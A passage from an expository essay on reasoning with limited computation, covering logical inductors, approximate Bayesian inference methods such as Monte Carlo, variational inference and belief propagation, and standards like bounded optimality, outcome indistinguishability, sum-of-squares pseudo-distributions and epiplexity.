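When a sequence of sentences has no efficiently computable pattern, the prices approach the frequency with which the sentences are true. An example is the sequence "the digit of pi at position A(n) is a 7", where A grows so fast that nobody could compute the digit by day n. If no trader can find a subset of these sentences that is true more or less often than 10% of the time, the prices approach 10 cents. At 15 cents, a trader could keep selling tickets for an average profit of 5 cents. If traders likewise can't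 find a pattern in the first digits, a logical inductor gives a probability of 30.1% in the Benford test.

### Calibration

Calibration means that among the sentences given a probability of about 80%, about 80% turn out to be true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that their reasoner is calibrated in the long run, as long as the share of true sentences converges. That share may never converge, even if every individual probability is reasonable. Suppose the first sentence states that a certain unpredictable digit of pi is even, the next 10 all state this about a second digit, the next 100 about a third, and so on. A reasoner should give each sentence a probability of 50%. But the sentences in each group are either all true or all false, and each group outnumbers all the earlier ones combined, so the overall share of true sentences can swing between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever.

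In such a case, the theorem guarantees only that the share of true sentences keeps returning to a value close to the reasoner's average probability. If the reasoner is tested only on sentences far enough apart that a fast program can work out each answer before the next test, the average error is guaranteed to go to zero. A poor calibration score on a group of related mathematical questions may therefore be bad luck, and scores are easier to interpret when the questions don't all depend on the same hidden fact.

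### Beliefs about its own beliefs

A logical inductor is a program, so sentences of arithmetic can describe its prices, including future ones. Such sentences can also refer to themselves, as in Tarski's proof, which can create paradoxes. Let S(n) be the sentence "the price of S(n) on day n is below 80 cents". Any price on day n seems to be a mistake, because a price below 80 cents makes S(n) true and each ticket worth $1, while a price of 80 cents or more makes S(n) false and the tickets worthless.

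Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of S(n) on day n approaches 80 cents. Traders buy when the price is clearly lower and sell when it is clearly higher. Because their orders vary continuously with the price, they cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 80 cents. The algorithm can find a price so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can reliably determine whether it is above or below. The share of true sentences in the series keeps returning to 80%, so the price is also a sensible probability.

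Unlike the formula in Tarski's proof, a price doesn't have to match the truth on the day it is set, so there is no contradiction. If the price on day n is 79.9999 cents, then S(n) is true, anyone with enough computing power can confirm it afterwards, and the price can later rise to $1.

Logical inductors also learn their own current prices, apart from tiny errors. Their current price for a sentence approaches the price they expect it to have on any later day, so they don't expect it to move in a particular direction. A reasoner could meet this condition without trusting its future judgment. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) give the example of a reasoner that assigns a sentence 50% and expects to assign it 0% later if it is true and 100% if it is false, so its expected future probability is also 50%.

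A further theorem excludes this. Roughly, a logical inductor's current probability for a sentence, conditional on its later giving that sentence more than 95%, is at least 95%. The theorem must allow a small margin around 95% because of sentences like S(n). If the price of S(n) is exactly 80 cents on day n, then S(n) is certainly false, but if one supposes only that the price will be extremely close to 80 cents, the right probability for S(n) is about 80%.

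### Objections and replies

All these guarantees concern the long run, and there is no useful limit on how long that is. One could set every price to zero on day 23, and the reasoner would still be a logical inductor. The same is true of any finite number of days, so no record of a reasoner's past prices could show that it meets or fails the criterion. Early prices can also be absurd. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a price of 12 cents for "A and B" on day 17, when the price of B alone is 1 cent. Dividing one by the other would make the probability of A given B 1,200%. (They cap such values at 100%.)

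The running time is impractical too. To enforce the loss limits, the simplest version of the algorithm checks every plausible combination of truth values for the sentences traded so far. A set of 100 unrelated sentences has about 10^30 combinations. The algorithm then searches for prices that suit all of the sentences together. It also needs much more computing power than the traders it protects against, so it doesn't show how a reasoner could be safe from opponents as powerful as itself. Stricter time limits on the traders would make the algorithm faster, but it would then miss patterns that take longer to find.

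A more technical objection is that the criterion counts winnings that nobody will ever collect. Someone who announced the perfect limiting probabilities on the first day and never changed them would fail the criterion, so meeting it is not the same as having the best probabilities. Take a series of coin tosses that the deductive process never reveals. By choosing the less probable result at each toss, a trader can find a pattern of 2k tosses with a price of at most 1/4^k. The trader spends 50 cents on such a pattern of two tosses, 25 cents on one of four tosses, 12.5 cents on one of six, and so on. The kth purchase buys at least 2^k tickets. The trader never spends more than $1, but each pattern comes up in some plausible world, so the trader's net worth has no upper limit. A logical inductor avoids this by raising the price of whatever pattern the trader is about to buy.

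Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical. They hope that relating practical shortcuts to a method known to work in principle will help engineers build reliable systems. So far, the result mainly shows that a single computable method can be coherent in the limit, learn both frequencies and logical relations, and reason about itself without paradox. Before 2016, nobody knew that one method could do all of this.

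In the comments on Yuan's post, Corfield raises a different worry, that the theory explains little about why a mathematician finds a particular conjecture believable. Often the reason is an analogy with a result in another field. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, replies that the prices will reflect any analogy that an efficient trader can turn into successful predictions. For example, if two lists of sentences about different kinds of object usually have the same truth values, the prices on one list will come to track those on the other. The mathematician Mike Shulman doubts that many real analogies can be written as such neatly matched lists. Benson-Tilsen's reply shows that a logical inductor can eventually use such insights, but it doesn't explain how anyone comes up with them.

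### Decisions and counterfactuals

Logical induction is a theory of belief and does not cover action, including the choice of what to think about. Someone who needs to know by tomorrow whether a bridge design is safe cannot direct the algorithm to work on that question first, because it has to price all the sentences that the traders bet on.

It is also unclear how well logical inductors handle questions about impossible situations. Mathematicians can say sensible things about what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, even though it is true. The natural way to get such an answer from a logical inductor is to divide the price of "A and B" by the price of B, where B is the impossible supposition. Once the deductive process has refuted B, both prices approach zero. Their ratio can then depend on tiny price differences that no trader would gain much by correcting.

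This matters for an agent that knows its own program. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In a comment on Yuan's post, Nate Soares, another inventor of logical induction, describes a case where the players are two copies of the same program. If the program outputs "defect", we want to say that the players would have done better if it had output "cooperate". But the program is deterministic, so it was logically impossible for it to output "cooperate". A decision theory for such agents needs a way to compare the two outcomes, and the logical induction criterion does not provide one.

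Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer later extended the approach to choices. In their 2023 theory, each hypothesis gives a recommended action and a predicted reward, rather than a set of tickets to buy and sell. A rational agent keeps testing every efficiently computable hypothesis and follows those that deliver the rewards they predict. Others have proposed training language models against bettors with limited computing power.

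Soares also lists games between limited reasoners as a possible use. In some of these games, each player is a program that can read the other's code. Mihály Bárász and colleagues studied a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of this program cooperate because Löb's theorem, a result in logic, makes the proof possible. Andrew Critch, who also worked on logical induction, extended the result to programs that can only search for proofs up to a certain length.

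Replacing proof with probability would let programs cooperate when a proof is too long to find, but it can also make the outcome ambiguous. Suppose two copies of a program play one round a day, and each cooperates if a logical inductor's price for a ticket that pays $1 if both cooperate that day is above 90 cents. At 99 cents, both cooperate and the ticket pays out, while at 1 cent, both defect and the ticket is worthless. Either price is accurate once the programs act on it, so traders have no reason to push a low price up. The outcome may therefore depend on which fixed point the algorithm finds.

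## What do approximate methods of inference give up?

Nobody can run a logical inductor on a practical problem, and exact Bayesian inference is infeasible on many large networks. Working systems therefore use faster methods that only approximate the correct probabilities. Bruinsma and colleagues point out that the standard arguments for Bayesian reasoning, such as Cox's theorem and the Dutch book argument, apply only to exact posteriors. Each approximate method has its own, weaker guarantee and fails on different problems.

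### Monte Carlo sampling

Monte Carlo sampling estimates an average by running a system on randomly drawn inputs. The typical error after N independent draws is σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of a single result. The number of variables does not appear in this formula, so 10,000 draws give an error of about 1% of σ whether the system has 20 variables or 20,000. A grid with ten points along each axis needs 10^20 evaluations for 20 variables.

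Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, N, halving it takes four times as many draws. Rare events require even more draws for the same relative precision. If an event has a small probability p, the error in its estimated probability, as a fraction of p, is about 1/√(Np). For p = 1/1,000,000, an error of 10% requires Np = 100, or 10^8 draws. After a million draws, there is a 37% chance that the event has never occurred, in which case the estimate is zero.

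Simple Monte Carlo also requires samples from the target distribution, and a posterior is rarely easy to sample from.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from a convenient "proposal" distribution and corrects for the difference. Each draw x gets the weight

w(x) = target probability of x / proposal probability of x,

and the estimate is a weighted average. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator corrects a survey in the same way.

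A good proposal can greatly reduce the number of draws needed. A standard Gaussian variable (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1) exceeds 4.75 about once in a million draws. If we instead draw from a bell curve centred on 4.75, half of the draws exceed 4.75, and about 540 weighted draws give the same 10% accuracy as 10^8 draws from the original curve.

Small mismatches between the target and the proposal multiply as the number of variables grows. The usual measure of their effect is the effective sample size, (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights), which equals the number of samples, N, if all the weights are equal and is close to 1 if a single weight dominates. In *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling*, Gabrié (2026) calculates that if the target and the proposal each consist of d independent copies of a one-variable distribution, the effective sample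 size is about N × r^d, where r is below 1 unless the two distributions match exactly.

Take a standard Gaussian target and a proposal with the same mean but a variance of 2. The weight for one variable is √2 × e^(−x²/4). Under the proposal, its average is 1 and the average of its square is 2/√3, so r = √3/2, or about 0.87. A billion draws are then worth:

| Variables | Effective sample size | Reduction |
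|---|---|---|
| 1 | 866 million | 1.2-fold |
| 10 | 237 million | 4.2-fold |
| 50 | 750,000 | 1,300-fold |
| 100 | 570 | 1.8 million-fold |

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that variance-based measures like this can be too pessimistic. In many large systems, the number of draws needed is roughly e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between target and proposal. In this example D is about 0.097 per variable, so 100 variables need roughly 16,000 draws, though the actual number could be much higher or lower. The number of draws still grows exponentially with the number of variables, and 1,000 variables need about 10^42.

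It is also hard to tell from the draws whether there are enough of them. Chatterjee and Diaconis use 100 tosses of a fair coin as the proposal for 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The target puts over half its probability on 70 or more heads, which the fair coin produces about once in 25,000 draws. A sample of 1,000 draws will probably contain no such result, and its weights give little sign of what is missing, so the estimated error can be small while the true error is large.

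Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest checking the largest weight's share of the total. This catches many failures. In one simulation in *Efficient Bayesian inference for two-stage models in environmental epidemiology* (2025), one weight out of 1,000 held over 40% of the total. But Chatterjee and Diaconis also give a case where the check fails. If the target puts half its probability on one value out of a billion and the proposal draws each value with equal probability, the weights look even until the sample includes that value.

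### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo, which dates from the early 1950s, explores the target distribution by a random walk instead of drawing each sample afresh. In the simplest version, each step from the current state x goes as follows:

1. Propose a nearby state x′ at random.
2. Divide the target probability of x′ by that of x.
3. If the ratio is 1 or more, move to x′. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio, or stay and count x again.

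If state A is three times as probable as state B, the walk always accepts a proposed move from B to A, but accepts only a third of those from A to B. Moves in the two directions are equally common when the walk spends three times as long in A as in B. The method suits Bayesian problems because P(E), the sum over all hypotheses that makes Bayes' rule hard to compute, cancels out of the ratio of the two states' probabilities.

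Given enough time, the share of steps spent in each region approaches the region's true probability, but the time needed can be impractically long. Suppose the target consists of two equal bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, whose centres are 12 units apart. A walk that moves about one unit at a time has to cross the gap to get from one peak to the other, but in the long run it spends only about one step in 50 million in the middle unit. A run of a million steps will almost certainly stay at one peak, so the estimated mean will be near that peak, when the true mean is halfway between the two. The recorded values will still look as if they have converged.

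Hamiltonian Monte Carlo makes longer moves by using the slope of the probability distribution. The state moves like a puck sliding over hills, where higher ground is less probable and each move starts with a random push. According to *Does Hamiltonian Monte Carlo mix faster than a random walk* (2018), theory suggests that its running time often grows only as the fourth root of the number of dimensions, while that of a simple random walk grows in direct proportion. This advantage does not extend to moving between separated regions of high probability, because the puck cannot climb higher than its initial push allows. *Repelling-Attracting Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2024) describes an example in which the chance of crossing falls exponentially with both the height of the barrier and the number of dimensions. It also cites a proof that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can be worse than a simple random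 walk at moving between such regions.

One remedy, called tempering, starts from a flattened version of the distribution, where moving between peaks is easy, and works towards the real one in stages. Gabrié considers this the state of the art for distributions with several peaks, but notes that the flattened version can be too different from the real one to help. For example, a simulated protein may unfold completely at high temperature, and its shape is then little help in working out how it folds.

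### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The user picks a family of simple distributions and searches it for the member q that is closest to the posterior. For unknowns x and evidence E, the search maximises

average over q of [log P(x, E) − log q(x)].

This quantity equals log P(E) minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from the posterior. Since P(E) is fixed, maximising the quantity minimises the divergence without calculating P(E). The search often finishes much sooner than a random walk would, but it can do no better than the best member of the chosen family, and more computing time does not remove the remaining error.

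The most common family of approximations treats all the unknowns as independent. Suppose the true posterior is a joint Gaussian over two variables, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The best independent fit has the right means but gives each variable a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, which is the variance it would have if we already knew the other variable. The true chance that the first variable exceeds its mean by 2 or more is about 1 in 44, but under the fit it is about 1 in 450,000.

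The fit is too narrow because this divergence is an average over q. It penalises q heavily for covering places where the posterior is close to zero, but hardly at all for leaving out places where the posterior is substantial. For the same reason, a single bell curve fitted to two distant peaks usually covers only one of them.

The error in a combined quantity, such as an average, can grow with the number of variables. The fit understates the variance tenfold for the average of the two variables above, and about 900-fold for the average of 100 variables with pairwise correlations of 0.9.

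Bruinsma and colleagues add that the errors build up with repeated use. In principle, a Bayesian can take in data one batch at a time without losing information, but if each update is approximate, the model gradually "forgets" the earlier batches. Some other variational methods overstate uncertainty rather than understate it.

### Belief propagation

Belief propagation divides the calculation among the variables in a network. Each variable sends each neighbour a message summarising what the sender's side of the network implies about that neighbour. The sender computes this message by combining its own table with the messages from its other neighbours and summing over its own possible values. Multiplying all the messages a variable receives gives its probability.

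Belief propagation gives exact results on a tree, where only one path connects any two variables, after messages have crossed the network once in each direction. This amounts to running variable elimination for every variable at once, so the method can handle thousands of variables if each has few neighbours.

When the network contains a loop, the same information can reach a variable by two routes, and belief propagation counts it twice, as if the two copies were independent evidence. In the network for "(A or B) and (not A or C)", it treats the two halves as independent, although both contain A, and gets the wrong answer, 9/16.

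With loops, the messages may also never settle, and if they do, there is no general guarantee that the answer is accurate. Engineers still use the method to correct transmission errors in mobile networks, where the loops are mostly long and the answers are usually right.

### Amortised inference

The methods above start again for each new set of observations. Amortised inference does most of its computation in advance by training a neural network to output posteriors. The trainer draws parameters from the prior, simulates data from them, and repeats this perhaps millions of times. The network learns to predict the parameters from the data, and its penalty is log(1/p) when it gives probability p to the true values. The exact posterior has the lowest average penalty, so a flexible enough network trained on enough simulations can come close to it. Each new case then takes a single pass through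 the network.

The penalty is an average over simulated cases, so it barely measures the network's accuracy on unusual cases and doesn't measure it at all on cases the simulator never produces. A network trained on simulated patients aged 20 to 60 will still produce a posterior for a 90-year-old, which may be badly wrong but look just like an accurate one. With many variables, almost every real case is new, so the network's accuracy depends on how well it generalises.

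One can correct a trained network by treating its output as a proposal for importance sampling or for a random walk. Gabrié reviews samplers that do this for a single target distribution. They converge on the right answer even if the network is imperfect. A poor fit often shows up as uneven weights or frequent rejections, though a peak that the network practically never proposes can still go unnoticed. Gabrié estimates that such samplers stop working somewhere between a hundred and a few thousand dimensions, unless the network is nearly perfect.

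### Probabilistic numerics

An approximate calculation leaves us uncertain about a quantity that is fully determined, so the uncertainty is logical. Probabilistic numerics represents this uncertainty as a probability distribution over the answer. Oates and Sullivan (2019), in *A Modern Retrospective on Probabilistic Numerics*, trace the field's development to work by Sul'din and Larkin in the 1960s.

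Hennig, Osborne and Girolami (2015), in *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations*, illustrate it with the area under the curve e^(−sin²(3x) − x²). A computer can find the height of this curve at any point in nanoseconds, but there is no simple formula for the area. The method has three steps:

1. Choose a prior over possible curves, for instance one that favours continuous but jagged ones.
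2. Calculate the true height at some points, and update the prior on these heights as if they were observations.
3. Work out what the remaining possible curves imply about the area.

With a suitable prior over jagged curves, the expected area equals the trapezoid rule's estimate, which is the area under straight lines joining the points. The probabilistic version adds an error bar. If the curve wanders like a random walk, the standard deviation of the area is inversely proportional to the number of points. Ten times as many points make it ten times smaller, while ten times as many Monte Carlo draws reduce the error only about threefold.

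The error bar is only as reliable as the prior. Hennig and colleagues found that a prior favouring very smooth curves gave much faster progress on the example above. On a jagged curve, the same prior produced error bars that were far too narrow.

Probabilistic numerics avoids assuming logical omniscience by treating a known formula as if it were unknown. The reasoner learns only from the values it has calculated, so its uncertainty becomes empirical and ordinary probability theory applies. The reasoner misses other useful facts that the formula implies unless someone builds them into the prior. Hennig and colleagues suggest that software could read the source code and check, for example, how smooth the function is. A logical inductor could in principle exploit any such pattern, but probabilistic numerics is fast enough to use.

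It can also help choose what to calculate next. In a problem about detecting planets from the motion of stars, Hennig and colleagues had to average over 19 unknowns. A method that evaluated the points expected to reduce its uncertainty most reached a given precision much sooner than Monte Carlo methods, even counting the time it spent choosing those points.

Error bars are especially useful when a calculation has to stop early. *ProbNum* (2021) notes that an accurate tsunami simulation may take several hours, but emergency services need an answer sooner. *Prob-GParareal* (2025) presents a solver for equations that describe change over time, and reports that in tests the solver's probabilities stayed well calibrated when it stopped before finishing. *Computation-Aware Kalman Filtering with Model Selection for Neural Dynamics* (2026) applies the idea to recordings of brain activity. When the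 researchers compressed a 30-dimensional model to 10 dimensions and then to 2, the error bands widened each time, which helps keep a cruder calculation from looking as certain as a careful one.

### Is "approximately Bayesian" a feasible method?

People often describe a brain or a machine as approximately Bayesian, which suggests that approximation has solved the problem of computing time. Predictive processing, a prominent example, is the theory that the brain uses layers of probabilistic models to predict sensory input, then revises its hypotheses when the predictions are wrong. The philosopher Andy Clark sees making Bayesian inference tractable as a major virtue of the theory.

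Individual steps of the theory can be intractable on their own. If each layer is an arbitrary Bayesian network, comparing a prediction with an observation is easy, but making the prediction is NP-hard. Revising a hypothesis is also NP-hard, even with a single yes/no hypothesis and a single yes/no prediction, because any number of other variables may connect the two. Finding the revision that best removes a prediction error is NP-hard however small the error is. Approximation with guaranteed accuracy is also NP-hard on arbitrary networks, so calling the brain's method approximate does not explain how it could be fast.

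Some versions of the theory assume that all the variables are independent or that all the distributions are Gaussian. These assumptions make the calculations quick, but for richly structured models the results can be arbitrarily far from the Bayesian answer. The objection is therefore that "approximately Bayesian" does not identify a particular procedure until someone specifies which models it covers and how close its results are to the Bayesian answer.

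Approximation succeeds on restricted classes of problems, which may be all that brains and engineers need to solve. In predictive processing, prediction and hypothesis revision become tractable if the networks have low treewidth, each variable has few possible values, and there are few predictions or hypotheses to consider. Whether the brain's models meet these conditions is an open empirical question.

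For continuous variables, distributions with a single, well-rounded peak are an important easy class. Zhou and Suzuki (2026), in *Towards the Query Complexity of Sampling under Strong Log-Concavity and Log-Sobolev Inequalities*, study how many times a sampler must look up the probability and slope at a point when the log probability curves downwards everywhere, by amounts that differ by at most a factor of two. To reach a fixed accuracy in d dimensions, the number of look-ups must grow faster than any power of log d. But an existing method keeps the number below any power of d, such as √d or the tenth root of d, once d is large enough, so high dimension alone is a mild obstacle.

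Fixed accuracy can still be too weak for rare events. Zhou and Suzuki (2026) point out in *On Complexity of Gaussian Sampling* that if a sampler's probabilities may be off by ε, the relative error for an event of probability p can be as large as ε/p. With ε = 0.01, a one-in-a-million event could come up 10,000 times too often. For Gaussian distributions in d dimensions, improving the accuracy takes few extra look-ups, since the number per sample need grow only with log(d/ε). In a million dimensions, cutting ε from 0.01 to 10^−8 increases this number by 75%. Even then, measuring the one-in-a-million event's frequency to within 10% by simple counting would take about 10^8 samples.

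A user can rely on these guarantees only if they know that the problem belongs to the easy class. Sometimes they can prove from the formula for the distribution that it has only one peak. They cannot prove this by running a random walk, because a walk that has missed a second peak looks the same as a walk on a distribution with only one. Bruinsma and colleagues recommend testing approximate methods on simulated cases with known answers, and they point to successes such as the search for the wreck of Air France Flight 447. Tests of this kind are good evidence about similar problems, but a user needs some other reason to think that the next problem is similar.

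## By what standard should a reasoner with limited computation be judged?

Coherence is a poor standard for comparing reasoners who all fall short of it. Lopez-Wild points out in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* that, under the ideal theory, a careful planner and a person who lives by horoscopes are equally irrational. People are also irrational by this standard if they skip calculations that would take more effort than they are worth. Savage made this objection using the example of calculating a remote digit of pi.

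### Thinking only as long as it pays

Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people rarely look for the best option. They decide what would be good enough and take the first option that reaches that level, which Simon called satisficing. At the 30-ingredient salad bar, finding the best salad would take 34 years at one salad per second. If one salad in a hundred is good enough, a satisficer who tries random salads at the same rate needs about 100 seconds.

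Satisficing doesn't specify how good an option must be to accept it. Under I. J. Good's "type II rationality", people should maximise expected utility after subtracting the utility lost to deliberation. Suppose the quality of each option is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and examining an option reduces utility by 0.005 on the same scale. If the best option so far has quality t, examining one more improves on it by (1 − t)²/2 on average. This gain equals the loss when t is 0.9, so the best policy is to accept the first option above 0.9, which takes about ten looks. If each look reduces utility by 0.02, the threshold falls to 0.8.

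In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned Good's idea into a rule for programs that must choose what to calculate next:

value of a computation = expected value of the action chosen after it − expected value of the action that looks best now − cost of the time it takes.

Suppose a firm can accept a contract that earns $1,000 if its bridge design passes a load calculation and loses $1,500 if the design fails. The design is finished, so its numbers already determine the result, but the engineer has not done the calculation and thinks the design has a 70% chance of passing. The full calculation costs $200. A quick check costs $20, catches half of the designs that would fail and never rejects one that would pass.

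| Plan | Expected payoff | Expected cost of calculating | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept now | $250 | $0 | $250 |
| Quick check only | $475 | $20 | $455 |
| Full calculation | $700 | $200 | $500 |
| Quick check, then full calculation if the design passes | $700 | $190 | $510 |

The full calculation is worth $700 − $250 − $200 = $250, so the firm should do it. If the engineer were 98% sure of a pass, the calculation would raise the expected payoff by only $30, and the firm should accept at once. Ordinary probability theory assumes a logically omniscient reasoner, who would never gain anything by calculating, so it cannot explain why anyone should calculate.

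Working out the value of a computation also takes time, as does deciding whether to work it out, and so on without end. Russell and Wefald's main shortcut was to value each computation as if the agent would act immediately after it. In the example, this makes the full calculation worth $250 and the quick check worth $205, so the engineer goes straight to the full calculation, which is worth $10 less than the best plan. When there are hundreds of possible calculations, finding the best order to do them in can be harder than the original problem.

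Bounded optimality, which Russell and Devika Subramanian developed in the 1990s, avoids the regress by judging whole programs instead of single steps. A program is boundedly optimal for a given machine and range of problems if no other program that runs on that machine does better on average. The firm could adopt the rule "quick check first, then the full calculation if the design passes", and an engineer who followed it would not have to calculate the value of anything. Somebody still has to find the program, which may take far more computation than the machine has, but this only has to be done once. Since the standard concerns averages, a boundedly optimal program can give absurd answers to rare questions.

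Psychologists have used the same trade-off to explain human biases. Davis's *Rational representations of uncertainty* reviews work on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to any number they have just considered. A random-walk sampler that starts at that number also stays close to it if it stops early, which is sensible when each further sample takes a lot of time or computation. Davis objects that such models usually take the Bayesian answer as the target and look for the best approximation possible with limited resources, although simple non-Bayesian rules sometimes do better with the same resources. Such models also risk explaining too much, because a theorist who can choose the penalty for further thinking afterwards can make almost any mistake look optimal.

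### Probabilities that no efficient test can fault

Another way to judge probabilities is to ignore how the reasoner found them and ask whether anyone could show that they are wrong. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts five-year survival. The board receives patients' files. The outcomes in them are either what really happened or the results of coin tosses weighted by the program's probabilities. The program passes if, for every test in some chosen class,

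| P(test accepts a file with a real outcome) − P(test accepts a file with a simulated outcome) | ≤ ε.

Suppose each patient's outcome is completely determined and half will survive, but no efficient procedure can tell who will survive any better than guessing. A prediction of 50% for everyone then passes every efficient test, although it is not the true probability for anyone. The same reasoning supports assigning 10% to "this digit of pi is a 7" over a range of positions, if nobody can compute the digits fast enough.

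Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access. The board may see only the files, or the files and the program's prediction for each patient. At the two stricter levels, it may run the program on any patient or read the program's code.

When the board sees the predictions, passing is essentially equivalent to multicalibration, which requires the predictions to be calibrated both overall and within every group in a chosen collection. Suppose a program gives 1,000 patients a 30% risk of death, and 300 of them die. The program is calibrated on these patients overall. But if 250 of the 500 smokers die and only 50 of the 500 non-smokers do, it fails multicalibration if smokers are one of the groups. The groups can overlap, and the collection can include every set of patients that a small program can pick out.

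A program that passes can be built by repeated correction:

1. Start by predicting 50% for everyone.
2. Look for a test that tells real outcomes from simulated ones with an advantage above ε.
3. If there is one, shift the predictions slightly in the direction that it reveals, and repeat.

Each correction reduces the average squared distance from the true probabilities by at least ε². That distance starts at no more than 1/4, so with ε = 0.05 there can be at most 100 corrections, however complicated the truth is and however many variables describe a patient. The final program is larger than the tests by a factor of about 1/ε². The second step is the difficult one, because finding a test that succeeds may require trying every test.

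Another limit is that the computation needed for multicalibration must grow exponentially with the number of possible outcomes, as *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) shows. This matters for systems with many variables because a joint prediction for just ten yes/no variables has 1,024 possible outcomes. A weaker guarantee avoids this exponential growth.

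The stricter levels of access are much more demanding because a board that can question the program can use its answers to easy questions to check its answers to harder ones. Even a simple test can then force the program to get hard calculations right. Dwork and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption about how hard it is to count groups of mutually linked points in a network, that some patterns of outcomes have no efficient predictor that passes even simple tests of this kind. They conclude that auditors of risk-scoring programs should be able to query the programs, since past predictions alone permit only weaker tests.

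Logical induction also tests probabilities against critics with limited computation, but it guarantees nothing about any finite period. Outcome indistinguishability gives a specific error bound for tests of a given size, but it needs a fixed population of cases to average over. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that an incorrect model can pass every efficient test.

A predictor can even be smaller than the tests it is judged by, which is not true of the logical induction algorithm. Dwork and Tankala (2025) prove in *Supersimulators* that for any yes/no function of n bits, there is a size s and a predictor no larger than s such that no test of size up to s^100 has an advantage above 1/10. The right s depends on the function, and the only general upper limit on it is n^(10^300), so the result is about what is possible in principle.

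### Beliefs that pass every simple check

Outcome indistinguishability compares predictions with data. Pseudo-distributions apply a similar idea to beliefs about a single mathematical problem, where the only check is whether a short argument can expose a contradiction.

Barak and Steurer (2014), in *Sum-of-Squares Proofs and the Quest toward Optimal Algorithms*, work with polynomials, which are sums of products of variables. The degree of a polynomial is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term, counting repeats. A pseudo-distribution of degree d gives an "average" to every polynomial of degree up to d, and it must pass these checks:

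- The average of the number 1 is 1, and averages add up as they should.
- The square of a polynomial never has a negative average.
- If the problem requires an expression to be zero, then the average of that expression is zero, and so is the average of its product with any other polynomial, up to degree d.

Every real distribution passes, but so do some sets of beliefs that no real distribution could produce. Suppose we divide three people into two teams and believe that each pair has a 75% chance of being on opposite teams. At most two of the three pairs can be on opposite teams, so the three probabilities can't total more than 2. These beliefs are incoherent because theirs total 2.25.

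To apply the checks, let x, y and z be +1 or −1 depending on each person's team. The product of any two averages −1/2. At degree 2, the check closest to failing is (x + y + z)², which averages 3 + 2 × (−3/2) = 0 and so just passes. At degree 4 we can also check (1 + xy + xz + yz)². Because x², y² and z² are all 1, this square equals 4(1 + xy + xz + yz), which averages 4 × (1 − 3/2) = −2, so the beliefs fail. They imply a probability of −12.5% that all three are on the same team, which the degree-2 checks cannot detect.

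Barak and Steurer show that, for problems whose variables have a limited range, either a degree-d proof of contradiction exists or some degree-d pseudo-distribution passes every check. The time needed to find one of these grows roughly as n^d for n variables. For yes/no variables, degree 2n is enough to expose every contradiction, but the work is then comparable to checking all 2^n cases. Raising the degree therefore takes more computation but rules out more incoherent beliefs.

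This makes sense of probabilities that ordinary probability theory rules out. Windows on Theory's *A different type of pseudo* (2015) describes a logical formula that only one assignment of truth values satisfies. The formula fixes the value of its seventh variable, but a pseudo-distribution can still give that variable a 60% chance of being true.

Windows on Theory's *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique, or do algorithms believe in unicorns?* (2016) considers a group hidden in a large network. Suppose each pair among 10,000 people has a 50% chance of knowing each other, except for a hidden group of 50 who all know one another. The chance that a given person belongs to the group starts at 0.5%. Outsiders know about 5,000 people on average and members know about 5,025, with a standard deviation of about 50. If the person knows 5,100 people, the chance rises to about 1.2%. The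 full network almost certainly determines who the members are, but nobody knows a fast way to find a group this small.

If there were no hidden group, an observer with limited time could not tell and would still assign much the same probabilities of membership. Windows on Theory compares this to estimating the probability that a unicorn has blue eyes. A limited reasoner cannot avoid such beliefs, since it would have to solve the problem to know that there is no group. No one has proved that low-degree checks capture everything an efficient reasoner could notice, though for many problems they match the best known algorithms.

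### Information for an observer with limited time

Standard information theory has the same blind spot as probability theory, because it measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could learn. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, describe three of its principles that seem to conflict with experience:

1. Deterministic processing cannot add information. Yet AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from its rules alone, ended up with megabytes of useful knowledge.
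2. The total information in two things does not depend on which comes first. Yet it is easy to multiply two large primes and apparently very hard to recover them from their product.
3. The best model of some data is the process that produced them, so a model has nothing more to learn. Yet a reader of a murder mystery has to work out who the killer is, while the author could simply choose one.

To resolve these conflicts, they limit the observer's time. Consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data X, and draw samples from them, within a time limit T. For each program P, add its length in bits to the average of log2(1/P(X)), the number of bits needed to encode the data using its probabilities. Let P* be the program with the smallest total. Then

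epiplexity = length of P*, and time-bounded entropy = average of log2(1/P*(X)).

Epiplexity measures the structure that the observer can find, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random.

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from coin tosses. Suppose it turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The ordinary entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, because an observer with unlimited time could try every seed, find the one that fits the start of the string and predict the rest. For an observer with realistic limits, the time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits. Almost all of this uncertainty is logical. The epiplexity is close to zero, since the best available model is a few lines of code that treat every string as equally likely. (These results assume that secure generators exist,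 as cryptographers generally believe.)

The second principle's failure bears directly on coherence. Suppose a fast model treats all pairs of primes of a certain size as equally likely and correctly predicts the product of any pair. Bayes' rule then requires it to identify the primes when it sees only the product. If factoring is hard, no fast model can do this. Finzi and colleagues prove more generally that if a calculation is easy but has no fast inverse, a fast model that fits it cannot obey Bayes' rule. A reasoner with limited time may therefore have to be incoherent to be accurate in the easy direction.

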